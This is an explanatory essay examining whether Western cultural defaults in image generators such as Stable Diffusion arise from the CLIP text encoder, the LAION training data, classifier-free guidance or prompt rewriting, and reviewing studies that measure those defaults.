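# Text encoder or training data: finding the source of Western defaults in image generators

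## The parts of an image generator and the question of cause

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Most of the generators that researchers have examined show a Western default, meaning that they tend to draw North American or European homes, ceremonies and people when the prompt names no country, culture or ethnic group. "A photo of a house" is a neutral prompt, and "a photo of a house in Nigeria" is a country-tagged one. Researchers have studied this default less than other biases. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that 32 dealt with gender but only six with geography or culture. The cause of the default could lie in the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers, or in the captioned images from which the rest of the system learned to draw, and these two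 causes are hard to tell apart.

In February 2023, Anders Kristian Munk, an ethnologist at Aalborg University, gave neutral wedding prompts to Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. His essay *Coming of Age in Stable Diffusion* (Anthropology News, 2023) describes the results. "Wedding ceremony for my daughter" returned couples facing each other on a lawn, the bride in a white gown and the groom in a suit or black tie. The white gown fits a Western default, but the images did not include a church, which one might also expect. Stable Diffusion drew church, Hindu, Jewish and Muslim weddings only when Munk asked for them.

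Other generators behave similarly. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022), minDALL-E, an early open model, produced only Western weddings for prompts about a bride until the researchers added "from diverse cultures". Porikli and Porikli's *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) notes Western settings and white couples in the newer model Flux-1's images of "people getting married". Both observations describe sample images and are not based on counts. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its own generator tends toward a "Western point-of-view".

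Munk also looked for the source in LAION-5B, the public collection of web images and captions behind Stable Diffusion. He found many indoor scenes and much more varied clothing, and Hindu dress dominated the results for "a marriage ceremony". He concluded that the typical Stable Diffusion wedding had arisen somewhere between the image collection, the text encoder and the network that makes the picture, but he could not say where.

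### From prompt to picture

Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of models from 2022, because anyone can download its parts and run them separately. *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, which hosts the models, divides the system into three networks: a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. The prompt "a photo of a wedding" passes through them as follows.

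A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and pads the list to a fixed length. The text encoder then produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. This encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Each position takes in information from the positions before it, so the vector at "wedding" also reflects "a photo of a". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, uses only the vector at the end-of-text marker to summarize the whole text. Stable Diffusion passes the vectors for all positions to the denoiser, so a researcher who measures the summary vector is measuring something closely related to the denoiser's input but not identical to it.

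The encoder gives the same vectors for the same prompt every time. One wedding picture differs from the next because the denoiser starts from different random noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that noise is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach, which saves computing because the denoiser works on the small grid rather than on the pixels. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, an image network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. It estimates how much of the grid is noise, and a routine called the scheduler uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner grid. This cycle repeats 25 times in Hugging Face's example. The autoencoder then expands the clean grid into the finished picture.

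The prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues define the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The layer computes a query for each location in the half-finished image, and a key and a value for each token from its text vector. These form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives a mix of the tokens' values in those proportions. CLIP's training fixed the vector for "wedding", but the denoiser learned the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values, so its training determined how that vector affects the picture.

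At every step the pipeline also applies classifier-free guidance. The denoiser makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the pipeline combines them:

final estimate = empty + s × (prompt − empty)

With s = 1, this is just the estimate for the prompt. Hugging Face's example sets s to 7.5, which makes the prompt's effect on the estimate seven and a half times as large. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the method as a way of trading variety for image quality. This loss of variety may be relevant to the Western default. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) reports a small experiment with two classes of points on a plane, in which guided samples crowded into the centre of the data. If guidance affects photographs in the same way, a generator trained on a collection where most weddings are Western,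 but plenty are not, could draw almost only Western weddings. Guidance has no training data of its own, but it could amplify a bias that came from the encoder or the denoiser.

### What each part learned from

OpenAI trained CLIP first, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Radford and colleagues searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, a list based on every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The cap limits how far a common word can outnumber a rare one, but it does not change the mix of images within a query. If most captions containing "wedding" accompanied pictures of Western weddings, then so did most of CLIP's examples for that word. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI released the model but not the pairs. Training adjusted CLIP's image and text encoders so that each image's vector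 lay close to the vector of its own text and far from those of the other texts in a batch of 32,768. The text encoder therefore learned about words from the pictures that accompany them.

The denoiser's data are public. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, took images from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, together with the alt text that web authors attach to them. Of their 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion have English captions. (The version now on offer differs a little: according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION released a cleaned collection of about 5.5 billion pairs after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse material.) CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by the research group that developed the model, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* give the stages of training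 that led to version 1.5:

| Training steps | Image size | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 237,000 | 256 × 256 | The English pairs of LAION-5B |
| 194,000 | 512 × 512 | 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B |
| 515,000 | 512 × 512 | English pairs with a high predicted "aesthetics" score |
| 595,000 | 512 × 512 | A later aesthetics selection, with the caption left out 10% of the time |

Leaving out some captions teaches the denoiser to work from an empty prompt, which guidance requires. Training changed the U-Net's 860 million parameters but left the 123 million in CLIP, the text encoder, frozen. These figures come from the project's README, a copy of which is on GitLink. In the original latent diffusion model, by contrast, Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and denoiser jointly on the same pairs, so the encoder had no separate dataset that could have shaped it.

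Even in Stable Diffusion, the two bodies of data are not independent, because the denoiser's images were selected partly with CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues started with about 50 billion pairs of images and text. They measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of each image and its text, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90% of the pool. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) treats CLIP-filtering as the main selection step in collections of this type. A simple estimator also computed the aesthetics score from CLIP's image vectors, and the two stages that used this score account for about 72% of the steps in the table.

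The filter used a smaller CLIP model than the one inside Stable Diffusion, but OpenAI trained both on the same private image-caption pairs. If CLIP scored white-gown weddings as better matches for their captions than other weddings, the denoiser's training data would contain too many of them, and replacing the text encoder in the finished generator would not correct that imbalance. The filtering is also a reason for caution about Munk's search, because browsing all of LAION-5B does not show what was in the much narrower set on which the denoiser did most of its training.

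### Component and dataset

"Encoder or data" combines two questions. The first is which component of the working model introduces the Western default. The text vectors for "a wedding" may already lean toward a Western wedding, or they may leave the culture open for the denoiser to fill in. The second is which collection of images and captions produced that behaviour. Each component has its own training data, so the encoder is not an alternative to data. A lean in the text vectors would most likely come from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, and a lean in the denoiser from LAION, possibly because CLIP was used to filter it.

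Published explanations do not always distinguish the text encoder from the training data. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who wrote the CompVis card, attribute the default to LAION's English captions and say that, as a result, "white and western cultures are often set as the default". They don't mention CLIP, although OpenAI collected its training pairs with a largely English list of queries. Munk writes that CLIP was trained on LAION-5B, which would mean both components learned from the same dataset. This is wrong for Stable Diffusion 1.x, because OpenAI had finished CLIP before LAION used it to filter the collection.

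Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* covers newer generators that have more than one text encoder or use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as the denoiser instead of a U-Net. Many now use T5, a Google network trained only on text, or a large language model as the encoder, sometimes alongside CLIP. Flux-1 has a transformer denoiser, so its Western weddings suggest that the default does not depend on the U-Net. We can infer little about encoders from them, because Flux-1 uses both T5 and CLIP.

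Some services also rewrite the prompt before any encoder receives it. In ChatGPT's version of DALL·E 3, the language model GPT-4 expands vague requests, and OpenAI tuned it to describe people more diversely. Rewriting can also work against diversity. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for people of 206 nationalities doing everyday things. One of the two models inserted "traditional" into the prompt for 50.3% of the images that showed traditional dress and 16.6% of the rest. Those prompts named a nationality, so the figures do not measure the default for neutral prompts, but they show that rewriting can add cultural content before the prompt reaches the text encoder. Outsiders cannot separate the parts of closed systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes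 the training data in general terms and identifies neither an encoder nor a denoiser.

### The counterfactual question

Researchers want to know how the images for a neutral prompt would change if only the text encoder were different, and how they would change if only the denoiser's training data were. Let W(e, d) be the share of images that viewers judge to be Western when the generator has encoder e and a denoiser trained on data d. Let e′ be an encoder without a Western bias and d′ a geographically more even dataset. The effect of the encoder is then W(e, d) − W(e′, d), and the effect of the denoiser's data is W(e, d) − W(e, d′).

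The separate effects of changing the encoder and the data need not add up to the effect of changing both. In an invented example, 90% of the pictures are Western in the original generator, 85% with only the encoder changed, 70% with only the data changed, and 40% with both changed. The changes remove 5 and 20 percentage points separately but 50 together. Because 25 of those points disappear only when both change, the encoder has no definite percentage share of the default.

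"Only the encoder" is also ambiguous. A researcher can put e′ into a finished generator, whose denoiser has only received vectors from e, or train a denoiser from scratch with e′. The first method tests the encoder in the running model and takes fairly little compute. The second also captures how the encoder affects what the denoiser learns, but training Stable Diffusion v1 took an estimated 150,000 GPU hours, according to the CompVis model card.

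The Japanese company rinna came close to this experiment while adapting Stable Diffusion to Japanese. *Japanese Stable Diffusion* reports that rinna's engineers first kept the denoiser fixed and trained a new Japanese text encoder on about 100 million images with Japanese captions. The Japanese prompt for "salary man, oil painting" (a salary man is an office worker) still produced a businessman with a Western face. They then trained the encoder and the denoiser together, and the face became Japanese. This suggests that the Western default came from the denoiser, but the evidence is one published prompt. The new encoder had also learned to produce vectors that the old denoiser could use, which would tend to preserve the old pictures. The second stage changed both components, so it does not isolate the effect of the denoiser's training data either.

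The answer affects what a developer would have to repair. If the encoder is responsible for most of the default, the developer can replace a fairly small network, adapt the denoiser to it and keep the image collection. If the denoiser's data are responsible, a new encoder will help little, and the developer needs captioned pictures from places underrepresented in the collection, as well as the computing power to train on them. Rinna's 100 million images came to only a twentieth of Stable Diffusion's training data, which is why the company fine-tuned the existing model instead of training a new one. If the CLIP filter removed usable pictures, some of the missing images may be in the raw web crawl, and a developer could recover them with a different filter before collecting anything new.

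## Measuring the default and removing other causes

A researcher has to show that a generator has a Western default, and how strong it is, before working out how much of it comes from the text encoder and how much from the denoiser's training data. The usual method is to generate images for a neutral prompt and for versions of it that name different countries, then see which country's images the neutral ones resemble. If "a photo of a house" gives nearly the same pictures as "a photo of a house in the United States", while "a photo of a house in Nigeria" gives quite different ones, the generator's default house is American.

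### Designing the comparison

The prompts in a pair should differ only in the place name, and both should be run with the same list of seeds. A seed is the number from which image software computes the starting noise. Two images made with the same seed start from identical noise, so the differences between them come from the text.

Pictures also vary a great deal from seed to seed, so a few images per prompt are not enough. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a formula for the margin of error. They study gender, but the formula holds for any score between 0 and 1, including the share of images that viewers judge to be Western. If a researcher generates N images at each of K settings, then with probability at least 1 − α all K averages lie within

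ε = √( ln(2K/α) / 2N )

of their true values. For eight settings and 90% confidence, about 250 images per setting give a margin of 10 percentage points, and 1,000 images give a margin of 5. These numbers are for one prompt. A generator with an American default for houses may have a weaker one for weddings, so each noun needs its own images.

A Western share of 90% also means little until the researcher states what share to expect. One reference is the world's population. About one person in seven lives in Europe, the United States or Canada, so 90% would be far too high. Another is the user's own country, in which case the same pictures might suit a user in Ohio but not one in Lagos. The third is the training data. If 80% of the captioned wedding pictures were Western (an invented figure), a generator that draws 90% Western weddings has mostly copied the share in its data and amplified it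 by 10 points. The training data is the most useful reference for finding causes because it separates copying from amplification, but it requires a count of the training images.

### Ratings from 27 countries

An early large study of the default used the second reference, the user's own country. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They took ten common nouns from a large set of image captions: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. The neutral prompt was "high definition image of a [noun]", and the tagged prompt was "high definition image of a typical [noun] in [country]". Each participant rated 80 images, half from neutral prompts and half from prompts that named the participant's country.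 They rated how well the house (or wedding, or road) in the image reflected those in their surroundings, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "to a great extent". Four trick questions, such as a question about apples with a picture of mangoes, identified people who were not paying attention.

The neutral images averaged 2.39 and the tagged images 3.49. The table lists the scores for some countries, averaged over both generators, and the gain from naming the country.

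| Raters' country | Neutral prompt | Country-tagged prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |

Americans' ratings rose the least when the prompt named their country, which is what an American default would produce. For Stable Diffusion by itself, their ratings rose by 0.05. When the prompt named no country, raters in the United States and Canada gave DALL-E 2's houses an average of 3.95, compared with 2.09 from raters elsewhere.

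The scores fit the word "Western" less well. Germans, Greeks and Finns recognized their surroundings in the neutral images about as rarely as Japanese and South Koreans did, and Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between rich Western countries and the others. India came second overall and first for DALL-E 2. The scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but had no relation to its income per head. For everyday objects, then, the default in these two generators was more American than European, and India was an exception.

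The sample limits how widely these findings apply. The researchers tried to recruit people in 88 countries, but they received only two responses from Nigeria, three from Kenya and one from Pakistan, and South Africa is the only African country in the results. The tagged prompts also contained the word "typical" and the neutral ones did not, so the tag was not the only difference between them. Each participant saw only two images per noun for each generator and type of prompt. For Stable Diffusion's neutral images, countries that found the pictures less realistic also found them less familiar, with a correlation of 0.62, so some low scores may reflect poor image quality rather than foreign content.

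### Newer generators

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar default in five newer open models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. They generated images in 36 categories, including houses, clothing, staple foods, and brides and grooms. For each category, they used prompts that named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States, and prompts that named no country. Each category had a "traditional" prompt, a "modern" prompt and one without either word.

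They compared countries by sorting the images into clusters. CLIP's image encoder turned each picture into a vector, principal component analysis (a standard compression method) reduced the vector to two numbers, and the k-means algorithm grouped pictures whose numbers were close. They then calculated what share of each country's images fell into each cluster. By this measure, two countries are similar if their images are divided among the clusters in similar proportions.

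To compare two lists of shares p and q, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m), is the sum of p · log(p/m) over the clusters and measures how far p is from m, the average of the two lists. The JSD is 0 when the lists are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they share no clusters. The final score is the harmonic mean of 1 − JSD and the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is high only when both values are high.

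In an invented example, 70%, 20% and 10% of the neutral images fall into three clusters. American images split 60%, 30% and 10% across the same clusters would have a score of 0.99 with the neutral images, while Nigerian images split 10%, 30% and 60% would have a score of 0.49.

In the real data, the American and neutral images had the highest score of any pair, an average of 0.892 over the five models. China and Korea followed with 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria with 0.864. The paper's sample pictures of couples, chefs and farmers are almost the same with and without "United States" in the prompt. The scores, however, show only that neutral images were about as close to American ones as Chinese images were to Korean ones. The study included no European country, so the result cannot distinguish an American default from a broader Western one.

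Part of the resemblance may also come from the period an image depicts rather than the place. Seo and colleagues measured whether each image was closer to the "traditional" or the "modern" pictures in its category. American and neutral images leaned modern in all five models, while images for the other countries showed no consistent lean. If a neutral prompt produces a chef in a modern kitchen, the setting could make the image more similar to the American ones, even though such kitchens also exist in Seoul and Nairobi.

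Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) study the other half of the pair, the country-tagged prompt, in *GeoDiv*. They generated 160,000 images of ten things, including houses, in 16 countries, with 250 images for each combination of thing, country and model. They then used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to record details such as roof shape and wall material. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick. FLUX.1-dev, by contrast, gave houses several storeys, a chimney and a porch almost regardless of the country.

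Every prompt in *GeoDiv* names a country, so the study does not measure the neutral default, but it does affect how researchers should interpret one. If a generator puts chimneys and porches on houses in Nigeria, its neutral houses will resemble its Nigerian ones, and comparing the two will understate the default. *GeoDiv* therefore also compares the generated images with real photographs. It scores variety from 0, when the answer to a question is the same for every image, to 1, when all possible answers are equally common. The things shown in the generated images averaged 0.44, compared with 0.60 for those in photographs that people around the world had taken for a research collection.

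The most recent large count for images of people covers two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted both for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic". He generated 400 images per prompt and model, 3,200 in all. DeepFace, a program that estimates race from a face, classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white.

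Sampling error is small here, but the classifier is a bigger worry. Balestri also measured skin colour and assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, which run from pale to very dark. His percentages imply that about 245 of Gemini's 1,600 people had type IV, V or VI skin, yet DeepFace classed only 65 of the 1,600 as anything other than white. Balestri points out that makeup and warm lighting can make skin measure darker, so DeepFace may have been right about many of these faces. He gives no error rate for DeepFace. Race is also an imperfect substitute for geography, since a white person could be in Cape Town or Buenos Aires.

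### The problem with measuring by CLIP

Many studies evaluate image generators with CLIP, because it can score how well any picture matches any text. Using it for this question is circular, because the text encoder being tested in Stable Diffusion 1.x is CLIP's own. Suppose that CLIP's vector for "wedding" lies close to its vectors for pictures of white gowns. The generator will then tend to draw white gowns, and CLIP will score those pictures as excellent matches. If a researcher replaces the encoder and the generator starts to draw a wider range of weddings, the average CLIP score may fall, making the improvement look like a loss of accuracy.

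Even without a shared encoder, CLIP can only distinguish images by differences it learned in training. If it gives similar vectors to houses in Ghana and houses in Jamaica, any clustering of those vectors will group them together. The clusters in *Exposing Blindspots* have this limitation. It does not explain why the neutral images were closer to the American images than to the Kenyan ones, but it is a reason to have people check the result.

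Basu and colleagues tested CLIP against their human ratings by measuring the similarity between each image and the text "high definition image of a typical [noun] in [country]". The similarity was higher for tagged than for neutral images, in line with the ratings. This is an easy test, because the tagged images were generated from almost the same text. CLIP did much worse on finer distinctions. A country's average similarity had no correlation with its average rating for tagged images (0.01) and a weak one for neutral images (0.34). When two images were compared for how well they represented a country, the one with the higher CLIP score matched the human raters' choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

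The errors also both favoured Stable Diffusion. Participants rated DALL-E 2's tagged images about 0.6 points higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the CLIP scores showed no significant difference. For neutral images, participants' ratings did not differ significantly, but the CLIP scores were higher for Stable Diffusion. A shared encoder inflating Stable Diffusion's scores would produce this pattern, but this is only weak evidence because OpenAI built DALL-E 2 around CLIP as well.

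Using CLIP's image vectors without any text did not solve the problem. The researchers predicted the rating of each Stable Diffusion image from the most similar DALL-E 2 image that people in the same country had rated. For neutral prompts, the mean squared error was about 1.4, worse than the 1.18 from guessing 3 for every image. They had four rated images per noun and country to match against, so a larger collection might do better.

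CLIP scores can also fail to reflect changes that people notice. Seo and colleagues had generators edit an image five times in a row to make it represent a country's culture. The CLIP score rose by 0.7% on average, while ratings by people from that country fell by 44%. The ratings combined image quality with cultural accuracy, so part of the drop came from lower image quality.

### Alternatives and their errors

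The alternative is to ask people who live in the places concerned. They do not always agree. More than half of the participants chose the most common rating in only 19 of the 27 countries in the 2023 study, and agreement ranged from 81% for flags to 41% for kitchens. The larger difficulty is that an investigator who swaps encoders, changes guidance and retrains denoisers has to measure the default dozens of times, and cannot afford to recruit 540 people for each test.

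A vision-language model can answer simple questions about thousands of images. *GeoDiv* checked four such models against the majority answers of three people on 240 questions, such as what a wall is made of. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the majority 86% of the time, and LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, 68%. Questions about culture are harder. Seo and colleagues used a vision-language model, with help from Wikipedia articles, to pick the best and worst of four versions of an image. They report that it agreed with human experts on the best version in 73.8% of cases and on the worst in 83.7%. Their appendix lists agreement for each model and country, counting only the original image for "best" and the final edit for "worst". Those figures average about 48% and 67%, compared with 25% for random choice.

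| Instrument | Study | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity between image and text | Basu and colleagues | 52.4% on pairs (chance is 50%) |
| Vision-language model, visible details | GeoDiv | 68% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Vision-language model, cultural quality | Seo and colleagues | 73.8% and 83.7% in the main text, about 48% and 67% in the appendix (chance is 25%) |
| Face classifier for race | Balestri | None reported |

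Errors of this size matter even when they are not biased toward any culture. If an instrument is right 86% of the time for both Western and non-Western images, and a new encoder reduces the true Western share from 90% to 70%, the measured share will fall from 78.8% to 64.4%. The 20-point effect shrinks to about 14 points because the errors push every measured share toward 50%. Researchers can correct for this by having people label a sample of the images and using those labels to estimate the error rates. The sample should include images from before and after the change, since an instrument may be more accurate for white gowns than for other wedding clothes.

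### Prompt rewriting

When a commercial service rewrites a prompt, any default the rewrite introduces comes from neither the text encoder nor the denoiser. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough test of this stage.

The researchers wrote 280 neutral prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", and made 31 further versions of each by naming a country or region and translating the prompt into a language spoken there. They sent all 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, three services that rewrite the prompt and return the new text along with the image. A language model turned each rewritten prompt into a vector. The researchers measured the distance between each country or region's version and the neutral version as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

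The American prompts were closest to the neutral ones in all three services, with average distances of 0.21 to 0.31. British prompts came next at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by German ones. Finnish prompts were the furthest, at up to 0.47. Language may explain some of this, since the neutral, American and British prompts were all in English, but it cannot explain all of it, because German prompts were closer to the neutral ones than the English prompts for Australia or India were.

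The rewriting also added stereotypes. More than three quarters of the rewritten prompts for Switzerland, whatever their subject, contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, such as "alpine" or "chalet". In prompts about Egypt, the rewriting added pyramids and sphinxes.

To test whether the added words changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and the versions rewritten by GPT Image 1.5 to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. They kept all other settings the same and used only English prompts, for the United States, Britain, Australia and India. A vision-language model described the images, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions. Rewriting moved the images further from the neutral ones for all four countries in Flux 2 and for three of the four in SDXL. Kangaroos appeared in the images for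 Australia, and cobblestones in those for Britain, only after rewriting. For India, the generators already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

This experiment shows that rewriting exaggerates the countries a user names. It does not show that rewriting makes neutral images American, because it did not compare neutral images from before and after rewriting with images of each country. One result suggests that the American default exists without rewriting. When the generators received the original prompts for the United States, the descriptions of the images contained no distinctively American words. Naming the United States may have changed little because the generators were already drawing American scenes. Alternatively, the vision-language model may have an American default of its own and not mention what it treats as normal.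 *Exposing Blindspots* also suggests that the default exists without rewriting, since it controlled the prompts to five open models directly and still found the neutral images closest to the American ones.

Prompt rewriting remains a possible cause of the commercial results on people. Balestri did not check whether the services had changed his prompts, and GPT Image 1.5 is one of the three services in which Urman and colleagues found a rewriter. His figures describe what users of those services get, but we cannot infer from them what the underlying generators would have produced from his original prompts.

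### Guidance

Guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image, is the other likely cause outside the text encoder and the training data. No published test has measured the Western default at different guidance scales, so the nearest evidence concerns gender. Rahman and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for prompts about a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist, at scales from 0 to 20, using the same seeds at every scale. They then used CLIP to score how masculine or feminine each image looked.

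The lawyers looked masculine and the librarians feminine across the range of guidance scales, and the scientists were split almost evenly, so guidance was not the main source of the skew for these prompts. The paper cites Kim and colleagues, who found that a correction for gender bias that works at one guidance scale may fail at another. A researcher who swaps an encoder and tests it only at the usual scale of 7.5 could therefore mistake a change in how the generator responds to guidance for a change in its default. Another reservation is that CLIP scores are circular.

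The main aim of the paper was to make such audits faster. Generating and scoring one image took about five seconds, so 1,000 images at each of eight scales would take 11 hours for a single prompt. The paper's alternative was a small model that predicts how the CLIP gender score changes as the image forms, which took a quarter of a second per sample. In 18 of 24 tests on new scales, its predictions differed from the real scores by no more than ordinary sampling variation. This shortcut has limited value for studying the Western default. Preparing it took 6,000 full generation runs per prompt, so an investigator with only a few prompts can generate the images directly. It would also have to predict a CLIP score for geography, which the human ratings give little reason to trust.

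### A short protocol

An investigator can remove both outside causes, and get a first look at the denoiser on its own, with the following runs.

1. **Use the raw prompt.** Run an open model locally and save the exact text that reaches the encoder. If a service rewrites prompts and offers no way to turn this off, report the result as a property of the service.
2. **Vary the guidance.** Generate images for the neutral prompt, the American version and versions for several other countries, with the same seeds, at guidance scales such as 1, 3, 7.5 and 12. If the Western share is already high at a scale of 1, guidance did not create the default. If the share climbs with the scale, guidance is amplifying it.
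3. **Run an empty prompt.** Generate at least several hundred images with no text at all, and have people label the houses, ceremonies and people that appear in them.

The empty-prompt run shows what the denoiser draws when no words direct it. It is equivalent to setting the guidance scale to 0, which removes the prompt from the calculation. If the software works this way, the prompts for a house and for a wedding must produce identical images at 0 from the same seed. Some programs instead turn guidance off at 0 and use the prompt alone, so it is safer to enter an empty prompt.

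In this test, the encoder still supplies vectors, but they are the same every time and contain no information about houses or weddings. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoiser learned how to use those vectors from the caption-free examples in its last stage of training. If most of the recognizable homes and people in the empty-prompt images look Western, the denoiser has a Western bias that does not depend on the wording of the prompt. A balanced mix would not rule out bias in the denoiser, because its training pictures could be varied overall but still mostly Western among those with "wedding" in the caption. That imbalance would appear only when the prompt contained the word.

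## What the encoder and the data could each cause

A text encoder with a strong Western lean will not necessarily lead to Western pictures. If the encoder gives every caption its own vectors and the denoiser learns its training data perfectly, the pictures for "a house" will follow the training pictures that had this caption, whichever encoder the system uses. The encoder can affect the default only if one of these conditions fails. It may merge different captions, or place them so close together that a real denoiser blends them. Guidance can then enlarge or shrink the effect.

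### When the encoder makes no difference

In training, the denoiser receives a noisy picture with the text vectors for its caption and estimates the noise. Training makes the average squared error of this estimate as small as possible. The best possible estimate is an average over all the training pictures that could lie behind the noisy one and that came with the same vectors. If no other caption has those vectors, only pictures with that exact caption enter the average. A denoiser that made the best estimate at every noise level would, without guidance, draw pictures in the same proportions as the data:

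p(picture | vectors for "a house") = p(picture | caption "a house")

The encoder does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "a house" are Western, then 70% of the generated ones will be too. This holds for CLIP and T5, and would hold even for a table that gave each caption a random serial number. CLIP's vector for "house" could lie beside its vectors for American suburbs without changing the result.

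The condition on the encoder is probably close to true. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a causal language model, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, almost surely gives different prompts different vectors. The vectors depend smoothly on the network's parameters, so the parameter settings that give two particular prompts the same vector form a set of zero volume, and training from a random start has zero probability of ending in that set. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, none of which found two different prompts with the same vector. The CLIP encoders in the Stable Diffusion family have the same causal structure, as *TIE* (2026) notes, but the proof assumes a language model's training objective, and CLIP was trained with a different one. Some different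 captions also become identical before they reach the network. CLIP converts text to lower case, according to Radford and colleagues, so it cannot use the capital letter to tell "Turkey" from "turkey".

No real generator meets the condition on the denoiser. A denoiser that had learned a finite collection perfectly could only reproduce the pictures in it, but real ones draw new houses. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) summarizes earlier research that links this to the way neural networks smooth over their training examples. Many prompts also match no training caption exactly. Perfect learning doesn't determine what to draw for those prompts, so the denoiser has to work from captions with similar vectors, and the encoder determines which captions those are.

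### Merging and blending

In an invented example, a training collection contains 1,000 pictures captioned "house", 700 of them Western, and 500 captioned "suburban house", 480 of them Western.

| Caption | Pictures | Western | Western share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "house" | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| "suburban house" | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Both, if the encoder gives them the same vectors | 1,500 | 1,180 | 79% |

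An ideal denoiser given the prompt "house" draws 70% Western houses if the encoder separates the two captions and 79% if it merges them. The pictures and captions are the same in both cases, so the increase of about nine percentage points comes from the encoder.

Those nine points still depend on the data. The merged share cannot rise above 96%, the higher of the two original shares, and it rises only because the suburban pictures are more Western than the rest. If the encoder had instead merged "house" with a caption whose pictures came mostly from Ghana and Vietnam, the share would have fallen.

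Blending is a partial version of merging. The encoder gives the two captions different vectors, but they are so close that the denoiser does not fully separate them. A simple way to represent this is to let each suburban picture count as a fraction k of a picture when the prompt is "house":

Western share = (700 + 480k) / (1,000 + 500k)

The share is 70% when the captions are separate (k = 0), 75% at k = 0.5, and 79% when they have merged (k = 1). *Conditional Flow Models* provides theoretical support for this kind of effect. It analyses networks that turn noise into data guided by an input such as a caption, and finds that smoothing across those inputs ties together distributions that should be separate and changes the network's final output.

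A larger denoiser, or one that trains for longer, should get better at separating vectors that are close but different, so an effect of blending should shrink. An effect of merging should remain, because the denoiser cannot separate identical vectors.

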